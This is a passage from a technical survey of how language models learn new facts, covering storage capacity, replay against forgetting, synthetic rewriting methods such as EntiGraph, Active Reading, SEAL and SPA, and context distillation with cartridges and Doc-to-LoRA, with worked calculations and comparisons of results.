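Variety mattered much less here than it did for the biographies. OLMo had already learned from a large corpus, and the tests involved continuing a sentence, which is closer to the training task than answering a question is.

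The decline implies what Chang and colleagues call a learnability threshold. If a fact reappears in training only after the previous gain has disappeared, its probability never builds up, however long training lasts. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the gain disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens. This matters for small updates, where batches are often tiny; Abonizio and colleagues used eight examples at a time. A 7B model gained more from each exposure than a 1B model, but longer earlier pretraining made no clear difference.

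### Storage capacity

A model could also fail to learn new facts because it has no room for them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify a fact. Choosing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. Their biographies allow 67,200 birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person's details take

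16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 ≈ 46.6 bits

The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

Models of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people, not counting the bits needed for their names. A 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

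Irrelevant text used up much of this capacity. When only one training token in eight came from the useful biographies, models that had seen each biography 100 times stored 20 times less information from them. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special token before every useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Mixing a few new documents into a stream of ordinary web text could cause the same problem.

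Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much each model would help compress the strings. Their figure includes everything a model memorizes, even text it could never use to answer a question, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure for facts.

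*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes. A few hundred articles are still tiny compared with the capacity of a 7B model, so the failures above more likely came from too few or too similar exposures than from a lack of capacity. However, the capacity experiments started with untrained models, and it is less clear how much capacity remains in a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

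### Questions before documents

Developers usually train a model on documents first and on questions afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that mixing the two worked far better. When the pretraining data included questions about half of the people in it, the model answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. To find out whether the order was responsible, Jiang and colleagues developed a method called pre-instruction-tuning. The model first trains on one set of documents together with questions about them, and then on the new documents, which need no questions of their own.

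The table shows the percentage of questions about the new film articles that Llama 2 answered correctly.

| Order of training | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All documents and questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions, then their documents, then new documents | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Questions mixed with their documents, then new documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |

The third order did worse than the fourth because the model forgot the questions while it trained on their documents. Its accuracy on the questions fell from almost perfect to 30 percent. Training first on questions alone and then on the mixture raised the 7B model's score further, to 48.1 percent.

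Jiang and colleagues then varied the order of questions and documents within the mixture. When the model saw a question three times and then its document three times, it scored 38.2 percent on the new articles, compared with 27.2 percent in the reverse order. Order mattered less when the model returned to earlier material. When it cycled through all the material three times, it scored 45.9 percent with questions first and 43.2 percent with documents first. The researchers suggest that questions teach the model how people will ask for facts, which affects how it stores facts from later documents.

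Some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. After training on questions and articles from fields other than film, the 7B model scored 36.9 percent on the films, compared with 23.6 percent after training in the usual order. On 93 questions that users had typed into Google, it scored 29.0 percent instead of 21.5. But the best closed-book result was far below the 72.2 percent that the untrained model scored with the article in its prompt.

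### Forgetting over repeated updates

Training Llama 2 hard enough to learn the film articles also made it worse at answering older questions. This effect grows when updates continue for years. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated years of updates with 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on the first month and updated it on each later month in turn.

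Li and colleagues tested two main remedies. The first was replay, which mixes old text with the new. They gave half of each update to the current month and divided the rest equally among earlier months. The second was to lower the peak learning rate from one month to the next, in addition to the usual rise and fall within each update. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

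Their scores compare the log perplexity of each model with that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower scores are better, and zero means the two perplexities are equal.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text, falling peak | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 |
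| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replaying older data while gradually lowering the peak learning rate preserved knowledge from earlier months about as well as periodic retraining did. It also gave better results on the current month and used 2.6 times less compute. Replay reduced forgetting far more than penalizing changes to important weights did.

Replaying old text doesn't always help. Replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but made them worse for PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and changes faster. Replay also mattered less for proper nouns in Wikipedia articles than for web pages in general, perhaps because later pages repeat the same facts. All these time-based tests use perplexity, because Li and colleagues couldn't get a clear enough signal from accuracy tests. But Llama 2's results on the film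 articles show that a model can predict a text very well and still fail questions about it.

### Updating fewer weights

Adapters limit forgetting by restricting what training can change, but this also limits how much the model learns. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in continual pretraining on billions of tokens of code and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA kept more of their earlier abilities but learned less of the new material, even when the added matrices had a high rank. Wang and colleagues describe another family of methods, which add a new component for each subject and freeze the old ones.

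Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, take a different approach. They replace one feed-forward layer with a memory layer, a table of a million keys and values from which each token uses only a tiny fraction. During an update, they train only the values that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. The score for slot i is

score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) · log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

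where c(i) counts how often the current batch uses the slot, B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and Bᵢ is how many of those use the slot. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that accounts for 1 percent of the batch's lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores 0.01 × log(1) = 0. One that accounts for only 0.2 percent but appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.002 × log(100.1) ≈ 0.009, so it is a better place for the new fact.

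In their main test, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory updates. The last method taught the models the new facts at least as well as the other two.

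Full fine-tuning and LoRA do poorly when trained on one fact at a time, as the editing experiments with depth-first training also showed. They learned much better from a stream of Wikipedia passages with many synthetic variations, but still forgot more than the sparse method. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from the choice of optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer.

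The main obstacle is that most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three of Qwen2.5 0.5B's feed-forward layers with memory layers and trained these on general conversations. The converted model learned new facts with less forgetting than full fine-tuning caused. This shows that a very small model can be converted, but not that a large one would fully recover from losing trained layers.

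### Hallucination after training on new facts

Learning new facts can also make a model less truthful about others. Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, or state more falsehoods as fact. A plausible reason is that this training rewards specific answers that nothing in the model's weights supports, so the model learns to give unsupported answers to other questions too.

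Pre-instruction-tuning could carry the same risk, because its best version trains the model on answers about films before training it on the articles. Jiang and colleagues scored how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, which doesn't show whether it became more likely to invent an answer when it had none.

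## Training on many rewritings of a small corpus

A model learns a fact more reliably when many differently worded texts state it, but a company manual or an obscure short story may state it only once. Researchers can add variety by having a language model, the generator, rewrite each document many times in different forms. The model that needs the knowledge then continues pretraining on the rewritings. The hard part is keeping the rewritings different, because a generator that gets the same request thousands of times starts to repeat itself.

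### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked with 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The texts contain 1.3 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the smallest corpus that they found in other work on adapting a model to a new field. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists its entities, which include people, places, objects and ideas.
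2. For every pair of entities and some groups of three, the generator reads the document again. It retells the content with the emphasis on each entity in turn, then discusses how the entities interact.
3. Llama 3 8B trains on these texts for two passes, with ordinary web text mixed in as about a tenth of the data to limit forgetting.

The texts vary because each is generated from a different pair of entities, and a document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs. For the story of Stern and Coppola, one prompt might be about Stern and London and another about the Bauhaus and Buenos Aires.

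EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the original corpus. Training on them raised Llama's closed-book accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse, and paraphrases in three styles helped much less than EntiGraph did for the same number of tokens. Llama without any of this added training scored 60.4 percent when it could search the original texts, so training on EntiGraph's tokens gave about 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval did.

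The model could use the texts for more than answering multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues asked models to summarize "Beach Scene", a science-fiction story. A model trained on the original texts described a painting of people enjoying a day at the beach. The EntiGraph model correctly described a character called Purnie who can stop time, though it called him a young boy when he is an animal.

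### Why accuracy rises and then levels off

Yang and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model to explain why training on rewritings of a document helps even though they add no facts to it. In the model, knowledge consists of links between ordered pairs of entities. The source states a small share p of all possible links, and a language model knows exactly the links it has trained on. At each step, EntiGraph picks two entities at random. If a chain of links in the source leads from the first to the second, EntiGraph writes a text linking the first to every other entity along the shortest such chain. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

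Suppose each step has probability q of adding a particular link. The probability that the model knows this link after t steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

Averaging over all links gives

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

C is approximately the share of pairs that a chain connects, and μₖ is the fraction of those pairs that have probability aₖ of being added at each step.

For example, suppose a text states only three links: from Stern to the Bauhaus, from the Bauhaus to the Nazi government that closed it, and from the Nazi government to London, where she fled. Four entities form 12 ordered pairs. The chain implies three more links, from Stern to the Nazi government, from Stern to London, and from the Bauhaus to London. Two of the 12 possible picks would add Stern's link to the Nazi government, because it also lies on her chain to London. Only one pick would add each of the others. The expected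 number of known links is therefore

3 + (1 − (10/12)ᵗ) + 2(1 − (11/12)ᵗ)

This rises from 3 to about 4.5 after 6 steps, 5.2 after 12 and 5.7 after 24. It can never exceed 6, because the other six links run backwards, such as from London to Stern, and no chain leads to them.

Yang and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to their results, where x is the number of synthetic tokens in millions:

accuracy = 64.5 − 13.8 × 0.9989ˣ − 8.5 × 0.896ˣ − 3.9 × 0.055ˣ

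The last term almost disappears within the first million tokens. The one before it halves every 6 million tokens, and the slowest halves only about every 630 million. The curve gives 56.2 percent at 455 million tokens and 59.5 percent for a synthetic corpus twice that size. Its upper limit is 64.5 percent.

The curve has seven adjustable parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The ceiling also lies well beyond the data. The simplified model assumes that one statement is enough to teach a link, whereas real language models need many. It therefore doesn't explain why a tenth paraphrase of the same sentence helps, though it does explain why text that connects distant parts of a document is useful.

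### Study strategies for each document

EntiGraph handles every document the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead asked the generator to propose strategies for studying each one, such as a timeline for a history article or questions and answers for a biography. The generator then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the generator is also told what kind of test to expect and writes likely questions before choosing its strategies.

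Lin and colleagues tested this on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. They generated about four billion words of synthetic text with each rewriting method. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.4 percent before this training, 15.9 percent after repeated training on the original pages, 25.7 percent with paraphrases and 47.9 percent with question-answer pairs. With Active Reading it scored 63.3 percent, or 66.3 percent when the generator was given information about the test.

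Without this training, the model scored about the same, 65.9 percent, when given the right pages in its prompt. But a 70B model scored 90.6 percent with those pages, so the 8B model's score was a low baseline. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, Active Reading reached 26.8 percent, far below the 44.4 percent that the same 8B model scored when given the documents.

Active Reading taught the model more than question-answer pairs did, and Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that its texts were more varied. When they checked 100 questions, the question-answer pairs contained slightly more of the answers than Active Reading's texts did, so coverage of the answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

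When Lin and colleagues added rewritten versions of other Wikipedia pages to the training data, scores on the original questions fell substantially. The scores recovered when they raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in as much ordinary pretraining text as rewritten Wikipedia, though they couldn't explain why. They then rewrote all six million articles into a trillion tokens of text. Training an 8B model on this text raised its share of correct answers on SimpleQA, the larger test from which SimpleWikiQA comes, from 7.3 to 23.5 percent. The 405B version of Llama scored 17.1 percent.

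Active Reading was still improving at four billion words, but it levelled off in other experiments. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared it with rephrasing, EntiGraph and question-answer pairs on QuALITY, using up to 700 million tokens, and none of the four matched the accuracy of a retrieval system before levelling off. An equal mixture of question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents kept improving and reached 67.0 percent, a relative gain of 2.6 percent over retrieval.

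Han and colleagues suggest that training on documents mostly adds facts, while training on questions also improves the model's ability to recall them. In support of this, adding question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records made training on the QuALITY documents more effective. Pairs about the QuALITY texts themselves helped even more, so the model evidently learned some facts from them too.

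### Rewarding the texts that help

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, measured which rewritings actually improve a model's answers and trained the generator to write more like them. Their method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for its output. The model writes its own training texts, called self-edits, which in the main experiments are lists of implications of a passage. Each round of training works as follows:

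1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, using LoRA, and ask it questions about the passage closed-book. They repeat this three times and average the scores.
3. They keep the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tune the generator to produce the 50 winners.

One round requires 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short training runs, which take about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Every passage used in this training also needs ready-made questions, which most documents don't have.

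After two rounds of reinforcement learning, Zweiger and colleagues used the generator on 200 new passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5 7B answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before training and 32.2 percent after training on the passages alone. With five self-edits per passage, it scored 41.0 percent without reinforcement learning of the generator and 43.8 percent with it. With texts from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it scored 39.4 percent.

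### Seven prompts for every document

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, tested whether any of this machinery is necessary. Their method uses the same seven prompts for every document and repeats them until there is enough text. The prompts ask for:

- an explanation of the key concepts
- a mind map
- a list of implications
- questions and answers that require critical thinking
- a case study
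- a discussion between two readers
- a teacher's explanation

Each of the seven prompts supplies an equal share of the synthetic tokens. Tang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of training tokens. On SQuAD, they used the same 200 passages and 974 questions as the SEAL paper, and they trained Qwen2.5 7B on texts it had generated. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

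| Training text | SQuAD, 120 million tokens | QuALITY, 455 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31 | 39.27 |
| Paraphrases | 86.86 | – |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.63 | 52.33 |
| SEAL | 74.23 | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22 |
| Active Reading | 90.25 | 51.75 |
| SPA | 91.27 | 57.03 |
| None, with the passage in the prompt | 91.38 | – |

SPA had the highest closed-book score on both benchmarks and came within one question of the open-book result on SQuAD. Its lead over Active Reading on SQuAD was ten questions out of 974, which could easily be chance, and plain question-answer pairs came within two points of SPA. At this scale, the amount of text mattered more than which of these methods produced it, except for SEAL.

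The QuALITY comparison matches EntiGraph and SPA on tokens but not on generators. EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo, while SPA used gpt-oss-120b, which is about 50 times cheaper and produced less effective question-answer pairs in a separate test, so SPA was probably at a disadvantage. The EntiGraph score also comes from the original paper. When Tang and colleagues trained on EntiGraph's published texts themselves, they got 55.64 percent with their own code and 54.50 percent with EntiGraph's. SPA's texts scored 57.03 and 56.64 percent in the same two set-ups.

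Fewer than seven prompts can be enough. In a smaller test on SQuAD with 22 million tokens, the full set scored 87.68 percent, and no single prompt did as well. But two prompts together, the implications and the critical-thinking questions, scored 88.19 percent. A set chosen for its results on SQuAD did slightly worse than the full seven on QuALITY, so the full set is a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know what users will ask.

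### SEAL's loss of diversity

With very little synthetic text, SEAL was more accurate than SPA and Active Reading, as one would expect from a generator trained on test scores. With more text, its accuracy stopped improving while theirs continued to rise. Tang and colleagues inspected SEAL's texts and found that many were nearly the same in content and format.

To measure this, they collected 105 texts for each of five SQuAD passages, cut them to 100 words each and compressed them with gzip, which shrinks files by removing repetition. SEAL's texts shrank to about a nineteenth of their original size, question-answer pairs to a ninth, paraphrases to a fifth, and the texts from SPA and Active Reading to a little under a quarter. SEAL's texts also repeated the same sentence structures.

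The reward helps to explain this. SEAL scores each self-edit by how much a model learns from that text alone, then trains the generator to imitate the highest-scoring ones. A text earns no extra reward for adding something the others lack, so if one style usually scores highest, the generator learns to use it almost every time. This does little harm when a model trains on five texts per passage, but by the thousandth text there is hardly anything new to learn.

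Diversity doesn't fully account for the results, however, because varied texts are useful only if they also explain the document well. Question-answer pairs were more repetitive than paraphrases but led to higher accuracy on SQuAD. On QuALITY, Active Reading produced the most varied texts and the lowest accuracy. Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the texts from each Active Reading strategy for five QuALITY documents. Many of these models did little better than the untrained one, and some did worse.

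### The cost per question

The SQuAD result took an enormous amount of text for a very small corpus. The synthetic tokens outnumbered the original ones by about 4,000 to one, so the 200 passages contained about 30,000 tokens, or 150 each. The cost was therefore

120,000,000 / 200 = 600,000 tokens per passage

120,000,000 / 974 ≈ 123,000 tokens per test question

Putting the right passage in the prompt gave the same accuracy as the training and added about 150 tokens to each question. Putting all 200 passages in the prompt would add only 30,000 tokens, a quarter of what the training used per test question.

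Training happens only once, though, while a longer prompt costs something every time. Yang and colleagues make this argument for collections that many users ask about. To estimate the break-even point, count reading or writing a token as one unit of computation and training on a token as three, a common rule of thumb. SPA's model trained on the synthetic text twice, so the total is

120 million + 2 × 3 × 120 million = 840 million units

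840 million / 150 = 5.6 million questions

840 million / 30,000 = 28,000 questions

Training would start to save compute after 5.6 million questions compared with a prompt that has only the right passage, or after 28,000 compared with a prompt that has the whole corpus. The second figure would be higher if the system stored the keys and values of the fixed text instead of computing them for each question. The first figure is lower for longer documents, falling to about 640,000 for QuALITY, which has about 5,000 tokens per document.

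The cost of generated text also depends on how much input the generator processes. Yang and colleagues spent over $5,000 on 28 million tokens of question-answer pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo had to process a whole article to produce a few short questions. EntiGraph's longer texts cost much less per token.

A developer could generate fewer tokens and accept slightly lower accuracy. SPA had already reached 87.68 percent on SQuAD with 22 million tokens, so the other 98 million added less than four points. *KItCAT* (2026) describes another way to reduce the need for generated text, by corrupting random input tokens during training so that the model can't rely on the exact wording. This partly substitutes for paraphrases, and combining the two gave the best accuracy.

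Long training on a narrow collection also causes forgetting. After SPA's training on QuALITY texts, Llama's MMLU score fell from 62.3 to 56.0 percent, and EntiGraph and Active Reading caused similar losses. Tang and colleagues left out replay, which mixes ordinary text into the training data, to compare the texts themselves. Including replay would probably reduce the loss.

### Questions that combine several articles

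Tang and colleagues also claim that SPA helps with multi-step reasoning. They rewrote the 609 articles of MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark whose questions draw on several articles, into 15 million tokens, trained two models on them and tested the models closed-book. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 60.91 to 86.64 percent and Llama 3 8B from 73.16 to 88.36 percent. But both models answered most questions correctly before this training, so many of the questions don't require the articles.

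Tang and colleagues print two questions that show how this can happen. One is who stands to profit from predicting the results of sports events, and the answer is "bettors". The other is which company held billions of dollars in "unlocked FTT" while acting as a customer and market maker for a related company. This question contains several clues to the same answer, and a model that has learned about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could answer "Alameda Research" from the mention of FTT alone.

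Training raised scores by 25.7 points for Qwen and 15.2 for Llama, but these gains could come from learning single facts. SPA rewrites one article at a time, so its prompts don't ask for text that connects two articles. Its gains over competing methods are also small for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test of 816 questions, which would make SPA's lead over EntiGraph ten correct answers. A more convincing test would use only questions that the model gets wrong before this training.

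### Errors and outside knowledge

The generator can add statements that the source doesn't contain. For models without instruction training, SPA's prompts include the warning "Avoid general background knowledge or any unmentioned facts". In one of the printed examples, the source passage about Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California, gives only the western boundary and names two major roads. The rewriting presents those roads as the eastern and southern boundaries, and adds that the local golf course is known for its scenic views and that Fresno is the fifth-largest city in California.

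Repetition can reduce the harm from such errors if each rewriting contains a different mistake, because the true statement still appears far more often than any one of them. But a generator that makes the same mistake each time could repeat it thousands of times and make the harm worse, and researchers have deliberately used synthetic documents to implant false facts. Yang and colleagues checked some of EntiGraph's texts by hand and found no errors, but they expect errors to be more common with difficult material such as research papers.

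Even accurate additions make the results harder to interpret, because the smaller model may learn facts that GPT-4 Turbo recalled from its own training data instead of facts from the source. Yang and colleagues point out that their 8B model scored 56.2 percent, higher than GPT-4's own closed-book score of 51.3, so GPT-4's recall can't explain the whole result. It could still explain part of the improvement from 39.5.

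When a model learns from texts it wrote itself, a stronger generator can't explain the gains. This approach worked well in SPA's SQuAD test, and it may even be better than using a stronger generator. Lin and colleagues got 66.3 percent on SimpleWikiQA when Llama 8B learned from its own texts and 62.3 percent when the 70B model wrote them. On QuALITY, however, Han and colleagues found that a 70B generator made synthetic documents more effective but made almost no difference for question-answer pairs.

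A model trained on its own rewritings of a corpus may already have learned the facts in pretraining. Lin and colleagues note that the pretraining data of every mainstream model included the Wikipedia information behind SimpleWikiQA several times, and SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia. For these facts, training on rewritings may partly make existing knowledge easier to recall, which is simpler than teaching a model the contents of a private document it has never seen.

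## Training a model to answer as if it had the document

When a model trains on rewritings of a document, it learns only from the token the generator wrote at each position. But the generator, which had the document in its prompt, computed a probability for every possible token at that position. Context distillation uses all of these probabilities. Two copies of a model process the same question and answer, but only one, the teacher, has the document in its prompt. Training moves the probabilities of the other copy, the student, towards the teacher's.

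### Context distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small model usually learns from a larger one. In context distillation, as *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out, teacher and student start with the same weights, so they differ only in their prompts. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss as

loss(θ_c) = average of KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ_c) )

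Here θ stands for the original weights and θ_c for the student's. The average covers many generated questions about the document, with answers that the teacher writes. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For teacher probabilities q and student probabilities p at one position,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

where the sum covers every possible token a. Suppose the question is whom Grete Stern married. With an article about her in the prompt, the teacher gives "Horacio" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of the answer. The student gives it 0.01. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative,

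KL = 0.9 log(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82

The gradient with respect to the student's score for "Horacio" (the input to softmax) is p − q = 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89, so training raises that score strongly. The gradient becomes zero when the student's probability reaches 0.9. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) argues that these full distributions contain much more information than the sampled answers alone.

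In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) tested this by training on the same synthetic conversations with two losses, next-token prediction and distillation. The task was to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, using knowledge from a textbook. On chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences, next-token training scored 24.9 and distillation scored 33.5.

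Some versions don't need generated questions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the student receives only the later part of a document and learns to predict it as accurately as a teacher that also has the earlier part. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each document to match both the teacher's output and its hidden states.

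### Learning from the student's own answers

When the teacher writes the training answers, the student only practises continuing text that began correctly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had not seen. They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

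| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Continual pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | 80 | 80 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

On-policy self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although its prompt didn't include the text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer mostly removed these phrases.

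Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) got a much worse result from on-policy training in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*. They trained models on one scientific or medical paper at a time and tested them on about 100 new questions per paper. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer comes first in the model's list, 1/2 if second, and so on. On the medical papers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.151 before training and 0.748 with the paper in the prompt. Distillation from a fixed set of teacher answers reached 0.399, but standard on-policy distillation reached only 0.324.

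The main reason is the loss. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Its gradient with respect to the score for token a is

p(a) [ log(p(a) / q(a)) − KL(p ‖ q) ]

In the Stern example, the reverse gradient is −0.067 and the forward gradient is −0.89. If the student's probability for "Horacio" were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the reverse gradient would be −0.001 and the forward gradient −0.90. The reverse loss therefore barely raises the probability of the tokens that the student most needs to learn.

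On-policy training also has trouble with long answers. Suppose the document contains the code ABCD and the student's answer begins with X. The rest of that answer trains the student on what should follow X, so it gets no practice in continuing from A, AB or ABC. It has to learn the code from front to back. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with random codes, on-policy recall collapsed when codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, even with the forward loss, while training on correct codes still worked.

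On the medical papers, switching the on-policy method to the forward loss raised the score from 0.324 to 0.450. Letting the teacher write the answers but keeping the reverse loss gave only 0.310. These results largely reconcile the two papers, because Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the forward loss worked best, although they derived their method with the reverse loss.

Cho and colleagues' own method combines both losses. At each position it computes κ, the forward divergence between teacher and student, and sets

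g = 1 − e^(−κ/τ)

The next token comes from the teacher's distribution with weight g and from the student's with weight 1 − g, and the forward and reverse losses get the same weights. With τ = 0.3, the setting for Llama, a κ of 3.82 gives a g of almost 1, while a κ of 0.03 gives about 0.1. The teacher's distribution therefore dominates mainly where the document matters. This method scored 0.486, the best result of any method tested but still far below the score with the paper in the prompt.

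It is less certain that on-policy training prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation to teach one model three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning lost them. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that another form of on-policy self-distillation caused more forgetting than a standard reinforcement learning method, and that training sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which teacher and student amplify each other's errors.

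### Cartridges: a trained cache

A model keeps a cache of key and value vectors for its prompt, and this cache grows with the length of the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues replace it with a much smaller cache, called a cartridge, and train its vectors directly while the model's weights stay frozen. The cartridge starts as the cache for the first few hundred or thousand tokens of the text. Context distillation then adjusts it until the model answers as if the whole text were in the prompt.

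A cartridge trained with next-token prediction on the raw text let the model recite the text almost perfectly but not answer other kinds of question, much like the Llama models that memorized film articles. Cartridges trained by distillation on synthetic conversations matched the quality of full prompts while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also let a model use a text longer than its context window. Llama 8B can process 128,000 tokens, but it translated better with a cartridge for a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook than with the textbook's first 130,000 tokens in the prompt.

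A cartridge also did less damage to unrelated knowledge than a LoRA adapter of similar size. As the added memory grew from about 0.15 to 1 GB, accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent with LoRA but only to 54.3 percent with a cartridge.

### Doc-to-LoRA: adapters without training for each document

Both cartridges and ordinary context distillation need a new training run for every document. Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network once, over a large collection of documents, to predict the adapter that distillation would produce. Such a network, whose output is another network's weights, is a hypernetwork. For a new document:

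1. The frozen language model processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes its hidden states from every layer.
2. At each layer, an attention module condenses the hidden states into eight vectors, however long the text is.
3. The hypernetwork turns these vectors into a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the second matrix of the feed-forward part.

Training the hypernetwork uses the same distillation loss as before but updates the hypernetwork's own weights. MEND is similar, but its input is the gradient for a single edit.

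On 100 examples from SQuAD, Gemma 2 2B with a generated adapter scored 87 percent as high as it did with the passage in the prompt. Ordinary context distillation reached 51 percent with 20 generated questions and 65 percent with 100. This comparison favours Doc-to-LoRA because distillation was still improving. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake their method with hundreds or thousands of questions. Cho and colleagues used between 600 and 1,300 questions per paper.

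*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With adapters for documents it had not seen before, the model correctly predicted 84.9 percent of the documents' tokens under teacher forcing, about 22 points more than without the adapters. The researchers have not yet tested the adapters on real tasks, so this result only shows that the model can recite the documents.

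### Storage, speed and combination

In the table below, the cartridge's time is for a corpus of at least 100,000 tokens, while the other two times are for short SQuAD passages.

| Method | Time to prepare new text | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridge | About 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs | A cache, on average 38.6 times smaller than the text's own |
| Context distillation, 100 questions | About 10 minutes | A rank-8 adapter |
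| Doc-to-LoRA | Less than a second | A rank-8 adapter for every 8,000 tokens or so |

A question may depend on several documents. The simplest way to combine their cartridges is to put one after another in the model's cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with pairs of company filings. When a question needed both filings, the model predicted the answer better with both cartridges than with one.

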